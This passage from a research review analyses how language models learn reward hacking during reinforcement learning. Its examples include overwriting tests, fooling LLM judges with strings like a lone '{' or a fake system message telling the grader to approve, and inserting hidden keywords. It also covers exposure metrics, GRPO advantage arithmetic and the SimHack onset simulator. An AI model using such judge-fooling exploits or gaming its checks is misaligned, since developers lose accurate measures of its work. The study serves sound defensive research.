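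The 85% figure is the share of passing solutions that cheated, not the share of all attempts. Honest passes were about 8% of attempts in the same setting, which implies that cheating solutions were a little under half of all attempts. These rates cannot be compared directly with the 79% in the overwriting experiment.

Jiang and colleagues did not train a matching copy on sound tests. The closest comparison is with runs that subtracted a large penalty from the reward when a detector flagged cheating. In those runs, 27% to 31% of attempts passed honestly, so the runs without the penalty had ended up with far fewer honest passes than the model could achieve. But the penalised runs varied widely, which an average across seeds would hide. In one set of ten seeds at step 120, one model solved 40% of the evaluation problems honestly, while another had stopped producing any code.

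In this environment, removing the prompt's permission to take shortcuts lowered the untrained model's shortcut rate from about 22% to 0.9%. In a variant where the model could edit the tests, the untrained model still took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts after "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" was removed from the prompt. Models therefore don't learn every form of cheating from training with a loophole. Some already cheat before this training starts, and the training makes that behaviour more common.

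### Open loopholes that went unused

In the original overwriting experiment, all three runs with the loophole ended in hacking. This is a small sample, and if each run had only a 60% chance of hacking, all three would still hack 22% of the time.

Wong and colleagues later repeated the experiment with ten seeds and 400 steps. All ten runs hacked on the standard problems, but only six of ten did on an easier set of the same size. The researchers extended the easy runs to 800 steps in case the other four were just slow, and the results barely changed. Those four models had the same loophole, reward and starting parameters as the six that hacked. The seed changed only the order of the problems and the random choices made during training, and these differences were enough to determine whether a model hacked.

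Other studies also found models that did not exploit a loophole. When Wu and Tang replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems and never rebounded to hacking, though Llama-3.2-3B did. In the arithmetic game of Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B hacked heavily if its earlier training examples included cheating. When the researchers removed the cheating examples beforehand, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

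The matched experiments give strong evidence that closing the loophole during training was enough to prevent hacking in the overwriting environments. Models trained without it hardly ever hacked, even when they later had the opportunity. When the loophole was open, whether a model learned to hack also depended on its earlier training, how often it could earn reward honestly, and chance.

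## How a model comes upon an exploit and keeps it

A model first comes upon an exploit by chance. Suppose the verifier is a language model that compares each answer to a mathematics problem with a stored reference answer, and it often marks a lone "{" as correct. One of eight rollouts on a problem contains only "{". The verifier accepts it, most of the other seven fail, and the group comparison gives that rollout a high advantage. The update makes "{" more likely on this problem and on others, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. The next batch contains slightly more such rollouts, and some of those earn reward too.

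Models have found exploits in training runs that weren't designed to produce them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a run in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics with rewards from a judge model fine-tuned for the task. After about 450 steps the reward surged, while GPT-4o's scores for the model's answers diverged from it and later fell steeply. Most of the exploits were single characters such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a run in which the model's answers collapsed to fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and a 72-billion-parameter judge kept marking them as correct.

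Reinforcement learning seems to work largely by making existing behaviour more common. *DeepSeekMath* compared a model before and after GRPO by sampling many answers to each problem. Training made the majority answer correct more often, but did not raise the share of problems with at least one correct sample. If cheats follow the same pattern, how often the model cheats before training should matter a great deal.

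### Counting rewarded exploits

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine this rate with the verifier's false-positive rate. They call the result exposure, the number of rewarded exploits to expect per training step at the start of a run:

exposure = rollouts per step × share of rollouts that use the exploit × share of those that the verifier accepts

For example, in a run with 256 rollouts per step and a judge that accepts "{" 63% of the time, a model that writes "{" in 4% of its answers would have an exposure of 256 × 0.04 × 0.63, or about 6.5 rewarded exploits per step. If it wrote "{" in 0.3% of its answers, the exposure would be about 0.5, or one rewarded exploit every two steps. A different string that the model writes in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts 20% of the time would have an exposure of about 2. It would be rewarded about four times as often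 as the rare "{", even though the judge is much more likely to reject it.

An early lead tends to grow. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* simulates a learner with three possible actions instead of a language model. The update to each action is proportional to its probability times its advantage, so if two actions earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common gets the larger update and becomes more common still. Even when the two start level, random sampling in the first few steps can put one ahead, so identical simulations end with different actions dominant. The same process could explain why some of the matched runs on easy coding problems learned to hack and others did not.

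### Why a hard problem helps an exploit

The advantage of an accepted exploit depends on how the other rollouts in its group do. Let q be the share of the group that the verifier accepts. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is q and the variance is

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

An accepted rollout's reward is 1 − q above the mean, so its advantage is (1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the same expression and points out that it weights successes most heavily when they are rare.

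The software that Lyu and colleagues used gives a slightly smaller number. By default, PyTorch computes a standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared differences by one less than the number of values. For a group of eight this multiplies the variance by 8/7, and the advantage becomes

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Two accepted rollouts out of eight therefore get +1.62 each, instead of the +1.73 in the example at the start of the report.

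An accepted rollout has an advantage of 1.87 on a hard problem where the verifier accepts a fifth of the answers (q = 0.2), and 0.70 on an easier problem where q = 0.64. Each accepted exploit therefore counts about 2.7 times as much on the hard problem. These values of q represent averages over many groups, because a group of eight cannot have exactly these shares.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a group produces its largest update when half its rollouts pass, because on the hard problem the credit is split among fewer successes. By the identity in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026), the advantages of the accepted rollouts, summed and divided by the group size, equal √(q(1 − q)), the factor that Bay and Yearick found for the whole update. This factor is 0.40 for the hard problem and 0.48 for the easier one, but on average the credit is split among between one and two rollouts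 on the hard problem and about five on the easier one.

The verifier also rejects some exploits, and a rejected rollout has a negative advantage. If it accepts an exploit with probability f, the exploit's average advantage is proportional to

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

An exploit is therefore reinforced only if the verifier accepts it more often than the model's other answers. With f = 0.63, "{" has an average advantage of about +1.0 on the hard problem, but about −0.02 on the easier one because honest attempts pass slightly more often.

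Dividing by the standard deviation only partly explains why a success counts for more on the hard problem. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers the training library used in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, this division may bias training according to difficulty, and users can turn it off. Without it, the advantage of an accepted rollout would be 1 − q, which is 0.80 on the hard problem and 0.36 on the easier one, so a success on the hard problem would still count more than twice as much.

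### Fourteen empty answers and seven judges

To test whether exposure predicts which exploit a model will learn, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge model supplied the only reward, and a rule-based checker recorded whether each answer was correct. The researchers looked for 14 kinds of empty answer that earlier work had shown could fool judges. These answers included "{", random characters, the word "True", an unsupported claim that the answer is correct, and a fake system message telling the grader to approve it.

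Before fine-tuning, the model almost never wrote any of the 14 patterns, which appeared in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. Even if a judge accepted every one, their combined exposure would be below 0.03. The researchers therefore raised the rates before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of them replaced with the patterns. Each pattern had a dose of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three such starting models and rotated the doses so that every pattern had each dose once. This made a pattern's dose unrelated to how readily the judges accepted it. Outside an experiment the two could easily be related, for instance if a judge more readily accepts a format that the model already uses often.

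Before each run, the researchers measured both parts of the exposure. They gave the judge each pattern as the answer to 471 problems and counted how often the judge accepted it. They also sampled 4,000 answers from the starting model to see how often each pattern appeared. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight rollouts on each of 32 problems per step.

There were 36 main runs. The researchers trained all three starting models with each of four judges, once on hard problems and once on easy ones, for 24 runs. They trained the same models with three other judges on hard problems only, for another nine. The last three runs were controls, which used the most vulnerable judge and models whose fine-tuning examples contained no patterns. Every ten steps, the researchers collected 200 answers and measured the share that used a pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge. They considered a pattern exploited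 once this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

Models learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which is how often the model initially wrote the pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and the highest initial frequency in only two. In five runs it had neither.

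The false-positive rate does much better on the easier question of which patterns a model exploits at all. The researchers compared the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one. In the runs with the first four judges, AUROC was 0.974 for exposure and 0.937 for the false-positive rate. This question is easier because either score can rule out the many patterns that the judge hardly ever accepts. One of the four judges, xVerify, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and no model exploited it.

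A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not indicate whether a model would exploit it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the 7-billion-parameter model exploited a fine-tuned judge but not the less accurate, untuned model it was made from, although both judges often accepted empty answers in tests. The paper's explanation was that the model in training was too weak to find the untuned judge's flaws. Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges with the starting models held fixed and saw a similar difference. On hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the untuned one in only one.

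The acceptance rates for exact strings explain this better. When the original study tested several meaningless symbols together, the two judges accepted them at similar rates, 29.5% and 23.6%. For "{" alone, Lyu and colleagues measured 63% for the fine-tuned judge and 13% for the untuned one. An average over several exploits can therefore hide a high acceptance rate for the one a model will write.

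### How much exposure it took

In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. Of the 13 runs on hard problems with at least one pattern above that threshold, 12 ended in exploitation. The threshold comes from the results for the first four judges, so the other three provide a fairer test. It correctly classified eight of their nine runs. One of these judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else. The researchers correctly predicted that a model that seldom wrote "{" would not exploit it.

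Higher exposure also led to earlier exploitation. The step at which the first pattern took hold was roughly 280 divided by its exposure. By this rule, the example with an exposure of 6.5 would take about 40 steps and the one with 0.5 nearly 600, twice the length of the runs. The model had collected between 234 and 804 rewards from each exploited pattern by the time that pattern took hold. This suggests that the model needs hundreds of rewards to form a habit in this set-up, and that exposure measures how soon it will collect them.

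### The same judges on easy problems

The 12 pairs of runs on hard and easy problems had the same judges and starting models. The original model had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy one five to seven times. In seven pairs the model exploited the judge on the hard problems only, and in the other five it exploited the judge on neither set.

Low exposure cannot explain the difference, because some patterns on easy problems never took hold despite exposures as high as 9.4. The judges were also equally lenient toward empty answers, accepting 14.7% of them in both the hard and easy sets during the first ten steps. However, the three vulnerable judges accepted only 19% to 23% of all answers on hard problems, compared with 61% to 67% on easy ones. These rates are close to the values of q in the worked example, and they give each accepted exploit about 2.6 times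 as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

Exposure leaves this out because it counts all rewards equally. When the researchers instead multiplied each pattern's frequency by its average advantage, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly because the new score ranked the unsuccessful patterns on easy problems lower. The comparison still has a weakness, because the hard and easy problems came in different proportions from two collections and the researchers did not repeat the training with problems from only one. But the gap in acceptance remained when they looked at one collection alone, so difficulty is the most likely cause.

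### Blocking one exploit, or planting only two

A developer who finds a flaw in a judge may block it. Lyu and colleagues tried this by repeating four of the runs on hard problems with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, but the model had originally exploited a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the model had exploited, and it exploited another instead, only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

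The researchers recorded their predictions before these four runs. Predictions based on exposure were right in three runs, and those based on the false-positive rate were right in none. In the fourth run, exposure pointed to the fake system message, but the model did not adopt it. The judge accepted the message 30% of the time, only slightly above the 26% acceptance rate for the model's answers overall, so the average-advantage formula would suggest this result.

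In the main runs, the 14 patterns together replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far from natural. Six further runs used only two patterns each, making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers tested three pairs, with two runs each, and chose them so that exposure would favour one pattern and either the false-positive rate or the model's initial habits would favour the other.

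| Judge | Pattern | Share of model's answers | Judge's acceptance rate | Exposure | Took hold first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | Both runs |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty explanation | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | Neither |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | Both runs |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | Neither |
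| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty explanation | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | Both runs |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | Neither |

Exposure correctly predicted the outcome all six times. The exploits took hold at steps 40 to 60, within the predicted ranges but sooner than the central estimates of 59 to 84. These runs are the best evidence that both factors matter, because the researchers made the predictions beforehand and would have got some of them wrong using either factor alone. The runs don't show that exposure can predict the outcome when two patterns are closely matched, because the researchers trained only models for which it clearly favoured one pattern. They dropped an earlier pairing because the measurements were too uncertain to show which pattern each factor favoured.

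The direct test of dose gave weaker evidence. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, each dose had 112 chances to produce an exploited pattern. This happened seven times at 4.0%, twice at 1.2% and never at 0.3%. The order is as expected, but randomly assigned doses would give a result this extreme with probability 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. All nine cases involved the same four patterns, so the test could not have given a p-value below 0.017. The controls are also consistent with a causal role for the dose. With the same judge on hard problems, all three models with planted patterns learned to exploit the judge, and none of the three without them did.

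### Why the exploit stays, and what can replace it

Once an exploit fills most of the rollouts, training compares every other answer mainly with the exploit. Suppose nearly all the answers are "{" and the judge accepts 69% of them. An honest attempt at a hard problem, with perhaps a one-in-six chance of being right, then has an average advantage of about −1, so training discourages honest work whenever the model goes back to it. If the judge accepted the exploit every time, all the answers in a group of exploits would get the same reward, and training on that group would leave the habit in place too.

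The original form of GRPO penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference model, which might slow such a takeover. Lyu and colleagues trained without this penalty, so their runs do not show whether it slows the takeover.

An exploit with a higher acceptance rate can displace the one that took hold first. In the two pairings where the first pattern to take hold had the lower acceptance rate, the other pattern later took over in three of the four runs. It passed the threshold for exploitation 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, and had replaced it by step 300. Early on, the judge accepted only about a fifth of all answers, so both patterns had large advantages and the more common one received more reward. Once "{" had become the normal answer, its advantage was close to zero, and "Thought process:", which the judge accepted 86% of the time, was the answer that scored above average.

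In the fourth run, the empty explanation had the higher acceptance rate, but the model had stopped producing it before that advantage could have an effect, and the first exploit stayed. Across all of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a second pattern took hold in six runs, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Exposure at the start of training cannot predict these changes, because training has altered the model by the time they occur.

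Geodesic found a similar sequence in simulation, where honest work received an average reward of 0.8 and a hack received 1. If the hack starts out rare, the learner first becomes mostly honest and then, with enough further training, switches to the hack. In the version without random sampling, the learner always ends up choosing the highest-reward action. A real model can do so only if it keeps producing that action, which did not happen in the run where the better exploit disappeared.

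### From planted patterns to natural ones

All this evidence about exposure comes from one small model in runs of 300 steps. The 12 successful predictions in the main runs are not fully independent, because those runs began from only three starting models. Exposure predicted the first exploit for all three, and for the six separate starting models in the two-pattern runs.

The researchers also knew what to look for and used detectors that covered 14 published patterns. A more capable model might come up with a different exploit. This kind of audit can rank the exploits on its list, but it cannot assess one that nobody has thought to include.

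The planting is the larger limitation, because it supplied what was missing. At the model's natural rates, the timing rule predicts the first exploit after more than 10,000 steps, although this extrapolates far beyond the data. The model in *From Accuracy to Robustness* needed only about 450 steps, without any planting. It was larger, and its training started from a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so it may have produced odd answers more often. Its rates may also have risen during training for reasons unrelated to the flaw. For example, a pattern that tends to appear in good answers can spread along with them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that models discovered a judge's planted preferences sooner when the preferred patterns already tended to appear in good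 answers.

The threshold of 1.92 and the timing rule do not hold in other set-ups either. At the untrained model's hack rate in Wong and colleagues' test-overwriting environment, exposure would be at most 0.23, and the timing rule would predict well over 1,000 steps before hacking took hold, but it took about 100 at most. The model, tasks, rewards and method of updating the parameters were all different, and any of them could change how many rewards it takes for hacking to take hold. Within a single coding environment, Deng and colleagues found that hacking did not always take over earlier when the initial hack rate was higher.

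## How rarity and task difficulty change the speed of discovery

In May 2026 Jessica Li of Prime Intellect published experiments testing whether an exploit's rarity before training and the model's remaining room to improve at the honest task affect how fast the model takes up the exploit. The experiments use the keyword environment, where the reward is (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score. The hidden score is 1 if the text contains an arbitrarily chosen word that the prompt does not ask for. Every run trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps with a batch size of 128, except for one repetition on a 3-billion-parameter model. A run took about half an hour and cost as little as $0.64.

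### Six words for a forest story

For the rarity test, Li asked for a story about an ancient forest, set no constraints, and rewarded a different word in each of six runs.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
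| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Above a baseline of about 1%, Li describes the relationship as log-linear, with each doubling of the baseline saving three to five steps. A simple model of growth gives this pattern. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the success rate p grows in proportion to p(1 − p), multiplied by a weight that depends on the training method. If that weight is constant, the odds p / (1 − p) rise by the same percentage at every step, and the time to reach 50% is

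steps = ln((1 − p) / p) / g

where p is now the starting rate and g is the growth in the logarithm of the odds per step. "Forgotten" started at odds of about 1 to 12 and took 11 steps, while "midnight" started at 1 to 63 and took 18. Both results imply that the odds grew by about 25% per step. But these are the only two words in the log-linear range whose speed Li could measure, because "whisper" was already past the halfway mark.

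At the same growth rate, "ocean" should have taken about 24 steps, "copper" 25 and "Tuesday" 28, but all three took much longer. Most of the data show the curve getting steeper as the baseline falls. Between "midnight" and "ocean" the baseline falls by a factor of 3.3 and the time rises by 26 steps, and "Tuesday" was half as common as "copper" but took more than twice as long. Only "copper" and "ocean" took nearly the same time. Li writes that the relationship flattens below 1% because an early search for the exploit takes up most of the time. The search explanation is reasonable, but a search would make the curve steeper.

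*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows why a search phase should have this effect, using a model that can give only two responses, one right and one wrong. The paper is about rare correct answers, but the same arithmetic applies to a rare exploit. Training changes nothing until a group contains both responses, which takes at least 1/(bp) visits to the task on average, where b is the number of responses per visit and p is the starting rate of the rare response. The time the rare response then takes to become common grows only with log(1/p). Halving p therefore doubles the lower bound on the average wait but adds only a fixed amount to the time after it.

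With 128 stories per step, the untrained model would write "midnight" about twice per step, "ocean" three times in five steps and "Tuesday" once in five steps. So the bend near 1% is roughly where a batch contains one use of the word, and a larger batch should move the bend to a lower percentage.

The wait for the first use cannot explain all of the delay, because "Tuesday" should have appeared within about six steps on average. One reward changes the model only slightly, so there were similar waits before the next few uses, but the word may also have been harder to adopt. Li chose the six words to range from a close fit with ancient forests to none, so the rare words also suited the story least. Training on "Tuesday" raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Li interprets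 this as a move from fairy tales to adventure stories. Training on "copper" caused almost no such shift, since a forest story can easily include a copper key.

The baselines are also uncertain. All six percentages correspond to whole numbers of stories out of 640, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. With one appearance in 640, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.004% and 0.9%. The experiment supports the conclusion that rarer words generally took longer to discover, but it doesn't establish the exact relationship between rarity and speed below 1%. The general pattern may not hold elsewhere either, because a higher initial hack rate did not always lead to earlier hacking in coding tasks.

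### Competition from the visible task

Li next kept the prompt and the hidden word "silver" the same and changed only how the visible score treated the prompt's constraints. The untrained model therefore wrote "silver" at the same rate in every run, so rarity cannot explain the differences.

| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until half contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
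| All constraints required | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest constraint counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one constraint was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all constraints | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven constraints | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Hacking came soonest when the visible task was too hard for the model or already solved, and later when the model could still improve at it. Li explains this as competition between the two rewards. If every text fails the visible task, or every text passes, rewards differ only by whether the text contains "silver". If the texts meet different numbers of constraints, much of the difference in reward comes from how well they do the visible task.

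By the same reasoning, a model learns most from tasks it solves about half the time, because its rewards vary most on them. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, trained a small network to pick such mathematics problems for the main model. With problems chosen this way from a collection of more than three million, five models reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer steps. If Li is right, this selection should also slow hacking, but Mahrooghi and colleagues did not plant a loophole to test this.

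How strongly the rewards compete depends on how the software computes the advantage. Suppose w is 0.3 and one text in a group of 16 contains "silver". The word raises that text's reward to 0.28 above the group average. GRPO divides this difference by the group's standard deviation. If all the visible scores are equal, the standard deviation is 0.073 and the advantage is +3.9. If the visible scores instead have a standard deviation of 0.15, unrelated to the word, the combined standard deviation is 0.128 and the word contributes only +2.2. Variation in honest work therefore weakens the signal for the exploit by more than 40% in this example.

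According to Prime Intellect's *Bring Your Own Algorithms*, the company's training software does not make this division by default. Its default advantage is the reward minus the group average, so the word would contribute 0.28 in both cases. If Li used the default, any competition must have worked in another way. Differences in honest work can still hide the word's effect, for instance when the text with "silver" breaks several constraints. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales updates towards a similar size, could also let the hidden reward move the model further when the visible reward contributes little.

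The step counts fit the competition account only loosely. With the average over all constraints, the visible score had more room to improve than with seven constraints, and it improved more, yet hacking came 19 steps sooner. The run with any one constraint and the run with the full average differ by only seven steps, which could easily be chance. Li's write-up reports no repeat runs and gives no value for w, so the contrast between 38 and 77 steps is the most persuasive evidence.

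Studies of other exploits support part of the account. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game, some models started cheating once their true score stopped improving, as Li would expect, but others abandoned correct solutions they could already produce. Deng and colleagues found that hacking emerged earlier when easy coding problems came first than under many other orders. They suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks.

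But an easy task encouraged hacking in Li's runs, whereas models trained with faulty judges exploited them only on hard problems. This is probably because the judge exploit, a lone "{", replaces an honest solution, while the word "silver" in Li's runs can be added to an honest text. On an easy problem, an honest solution usually earns full reward, so the model has little to gain from answering "{". But a text that meets every constraint earns 1 − w without "silver" and 1 with it, so the model has a reason to add the word even after it has mastered the task. Easy tasks should therefore protect against exploits that replace honest work, but not against those that add to its reward.

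### Rules and instructions that backfired

In another run, Li added a rule that no word may contain the letter "v". The model took up the "silver" exploit more readily, even though the word breaks this rule. Li's explanation is that many ordinary words contain a "v", so the rule also made the visible score harder to raise and left the hidden reward as the easier one to pursue.

The penalty was probably too small to deter the model in any case. If the new rule was one of ten equally weighted constraints, a text that broke it by including "silver" lost (1 − w)/10 in reward and gained w. Including the word still raised the total reward whenever w was greater than 1/11, or about 0.09. To remove the incentive, the penalty for breaking a rule against a known exploit has to be larger than the reward from the exploit.

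Li also put instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets a model's general behaviour before the user's request. One told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. Another gave it permission to "optimize for any scoring patterns". Li also included a control run with no hidden reward. In the 1-billion-parameter model, hacking took off at step 41 with the restriction, 51 with the permission and 64 with no system prompt. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it took off at step 53 with the restriction and 66 with no system prompt, but not within 100 steps with the permission.

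The restriction sped up hacking in both models. Li suggests that naming metals made "silver" more likely and that small models handle "do not" poorly. An easy check would be to count how often each untrained model writes "silver" under each prompt. If the restriction raises that rate, this is another case where a more common exploit spread sooner. The effect of permission is much less certain because it went in opposite directions in the two models. Li also takes the experiments as evidence that the larger model hacks more slowly, but without a system prompt the difference was only two steps.

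### The peak in reward variance

In every run that ended in hacking, Li found that the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of take-off, which Li defines as the step when "silver" first appears in more than 50% of texts and stays above that level. The variance was near zero at first because almost no text contained the word. It rose as the share of texts containing "silver" climbed to about half over roughly 20 steps, then fell back towards zero as nearly every text came to include the word.

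Most of this follows from arithmetic, because a score of 0 or 1 varies most when half the texts score 1. The definition of take-off therefore almost guarantees a peak near the 50% mark, which is too late to serve as a warning. The peak does indicate that many groups were mixed at the same time, with "silver" in some texts and not in others. If the model had used the word in every text on some topics and in none on others, the variance within groups would have stayed low even when half of all texts contained it.

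### Whether an exploit can be too rare

Li concludes that there is "no rarity floor" for hacks, and that any exploit with a nonzero probability is on its way to being amplified. The evidence for hacks below 0.2% comes from one word in one run. The environment also favoured that word, because every prompt offered the hidden reward, every use of the word earned it, and the story had no constraints that the word could make harder to meet.

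The lack of constraints matters because an exploit can become rarer before it is first rewarded. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this effect for rare correct answers. If an answer's probability is far below one divided by the number of rollouts in a group, the model will probably not produce it, so it gets no reinforcement. Its probability then falls as training raises the probability of other answers, because the probabilities must add up to one. In the forest runs, training probably had little else to reinforce, so "Tuesday" could stay at its starting rate until the model happened to use it. In an environment where the model is quickly learning honest solutions, a rare exploit could disappear before it is ever rewarded.

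In other experiments, some exploits did not spread. When Lyu and colleagues trained a model without planted patterns against an easily fooled judge, only five of its 76,800 answers (about 0.007%) used any of the 14 known exploits, far below the rate for "Tuesday", and none took hold in 300 steps. Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly on the arithmetic game never learned to cheat. A longer run might have changed either result, so neither proves that a floor exists. But developers train for a limited number of steps, so an exploit that would need 10,000 steps to spread is harmless in a run of 300.

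A stronger test would separate rarity from poor fit to the story by planting the same word at several starting rates, as Lyu and colleagues did with their patterns. It would also vary how many tasks reward the word, how reliably they do so, and how much the word lowers the honest score. The test could also use an exploit that is harder to carry out than writing one word. When Wang and colleagues disguised leaked answers as calculations, hacking still took over, but more slowly, though every prompt contained what the model needed.

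Repeating the runs would be cheap, since ten runs for each of the six words would cost about $38 at $0.64 per run. Testing much rarer words would take longer, because with Li's batch size, a word that appears once in 100,000 stories would first appear after about 800 steps on average.

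## Predicting when hacking takes over a training run

Developers cannot always close every loophole before training. If they knew roughly when hacking would take over a run, they could stop the run earlier or choose settings that delay the hacking. Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, that forecasts the timing before a run begins, using records of earlier and cheaper runs.

The records come from 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode problems, with 75,399 training steps and more than 19.3 million rollouts. Collecting them took about 9,000 hours on A100 processors. The runs cover 33 training recipes, each defined by its starting model (Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-4B), the training problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the number of rollouts per problem. In 305 runs the model could replace `run_tests`, and in the other 20 it could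 earn full reward by hard-coding the examples given in the prompt.

Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. If a run never reaches that level, they record its last step as the onset. This definition marks onset late, since a model can hack in 40% of its rollouts without reaching it. Lyu and colleagues use a rise of only 5 percentage points, so onset steps from the two studies are not comparable.

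### Why one number is not enough

The baseline hack rate is the simplest predictor of when hacking takes over, but it can be unreliable. Prime Intellect found that rarer words generally took longer to spread. In Deng and colleagues' coding runs, however, a model with a higher baseline sometimes reached onset much later than one with a lower baseline. Onset also varied a lot for the same starting model when only the problem order, the number of rollouts or the learning rate changed.

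Two models with the same average hack rate can train differently under GRPO, which compares rollouts on the same problem. Suppose both hack in 1% of their rollouts, but the first hacks occasionally on every problem, while the second hacks every time on 1% of the problems and never on the rest. Training reinforces hacking only in the first model, because only its groups mix hacks with other answers.

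The step at which hacking takes over also depends on chance. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B ten times with each of eight recipes, changing only the random seed within a recipe. They repeatedly split each set of ten runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets. The medians differed by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for one recipe. Forecasting a single onset step would therefore be misleading. SimHack instead simulates each recipe 100 times and reports the spread of onsets.

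### How the simulator works

SimHack simulates training without a language model. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities that the simulated model's next attempt will be correct, a hack, or something else, such as an honest failure. At each step, it uses these probabilities to draw rollouts for the problems that the recipe schedules, then updates the probabilities for all the problems, including those without rollouts at that step.

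The update adapts a method from *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) for predicting how a model's error on a test example changes during ordinary training. At each step, the method multiplies the current error by one fitted number and adds another, and both numbers depend on the training examples in that step. In the paper's illustration, two training examples each halve an error that starts at 100, so whichever comes first lowers it by 50 and the other lowers it by 25. A method that gives each example a fixed score to add or subtract cannot represent this.

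SimHack applies the same kind of update to log-odds. For each problem it tracks how far training has shifted the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of hacking and the probability of "other", and does the same for correct answers. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over several steps, the update is

new shift = (1 + ηA) × old shift + ηb

Here η follows the recipe's learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the shift that training has already produced, and b adds a new one. Both depend on the rollouts just drawn, weighted by their advantages as in GRPO. Each problem has fitted numbers for how strongly its correct answers and hacks affect other problems, and how strongly theirs affect it, so hacking can spread from one problem to another.

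A toy example has two problems and a step that trains only on the first. The simulator draws eight rollouts, one hack and seven failures, so the hack has an advantage of about +2.65. Suppose the fitted numbers turn this into an ηb of 0.8 for hacking on problem 1 and 0.5 on problem 2, with no effect on correct answers. All the shifts start at zero, so A has no effect yet. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds on problem 1 multiplies the ratio of hacking to "other" by e^0.8, or about 2.2, and adding 0.5 on problem 2 multiplies it by about 1.6. The simulator then rescales the three probabilities for each problem to add up to one.

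| | Correct | Hacking | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, before | 10.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| Problem 1, after | 8.9% | 19.8% | 71.3% |
| Problem 2, before | 30.0% | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Problem 2, after | 29.6% | 3.3% | 67.1% |

Hacking has become more likely on problem 2, which the model did not attempt. If the next step has the same ηb and an ηA of 0.1, the shift for hacking on problem 1 becomes 1.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.68, and the probability of hacking there rises to about 37%. (The effects in this example are much larger than one real step would produce.)

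Deng and colleagues fit all these numbers to the rollout counts from a few real runs, called reference runs. Guu and colleagues found 20 to 60 training steps per training example more than sufficient for their method. At that rate, the 992 problems here would require about 20,000 to 60,000 steps, but ten reference runs of average length have only about 2,400 in total. SimHack can work with fewer steps partly because it describes each problem's influence with a short list of numbers instead of fitting a separate effect for every pair of problems.

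To forecast a new recipe, the researchers also need the starting model's probabilities on each problem. They estimate these by sampling from the model before training, without using any rollouts from the run they want to predict.

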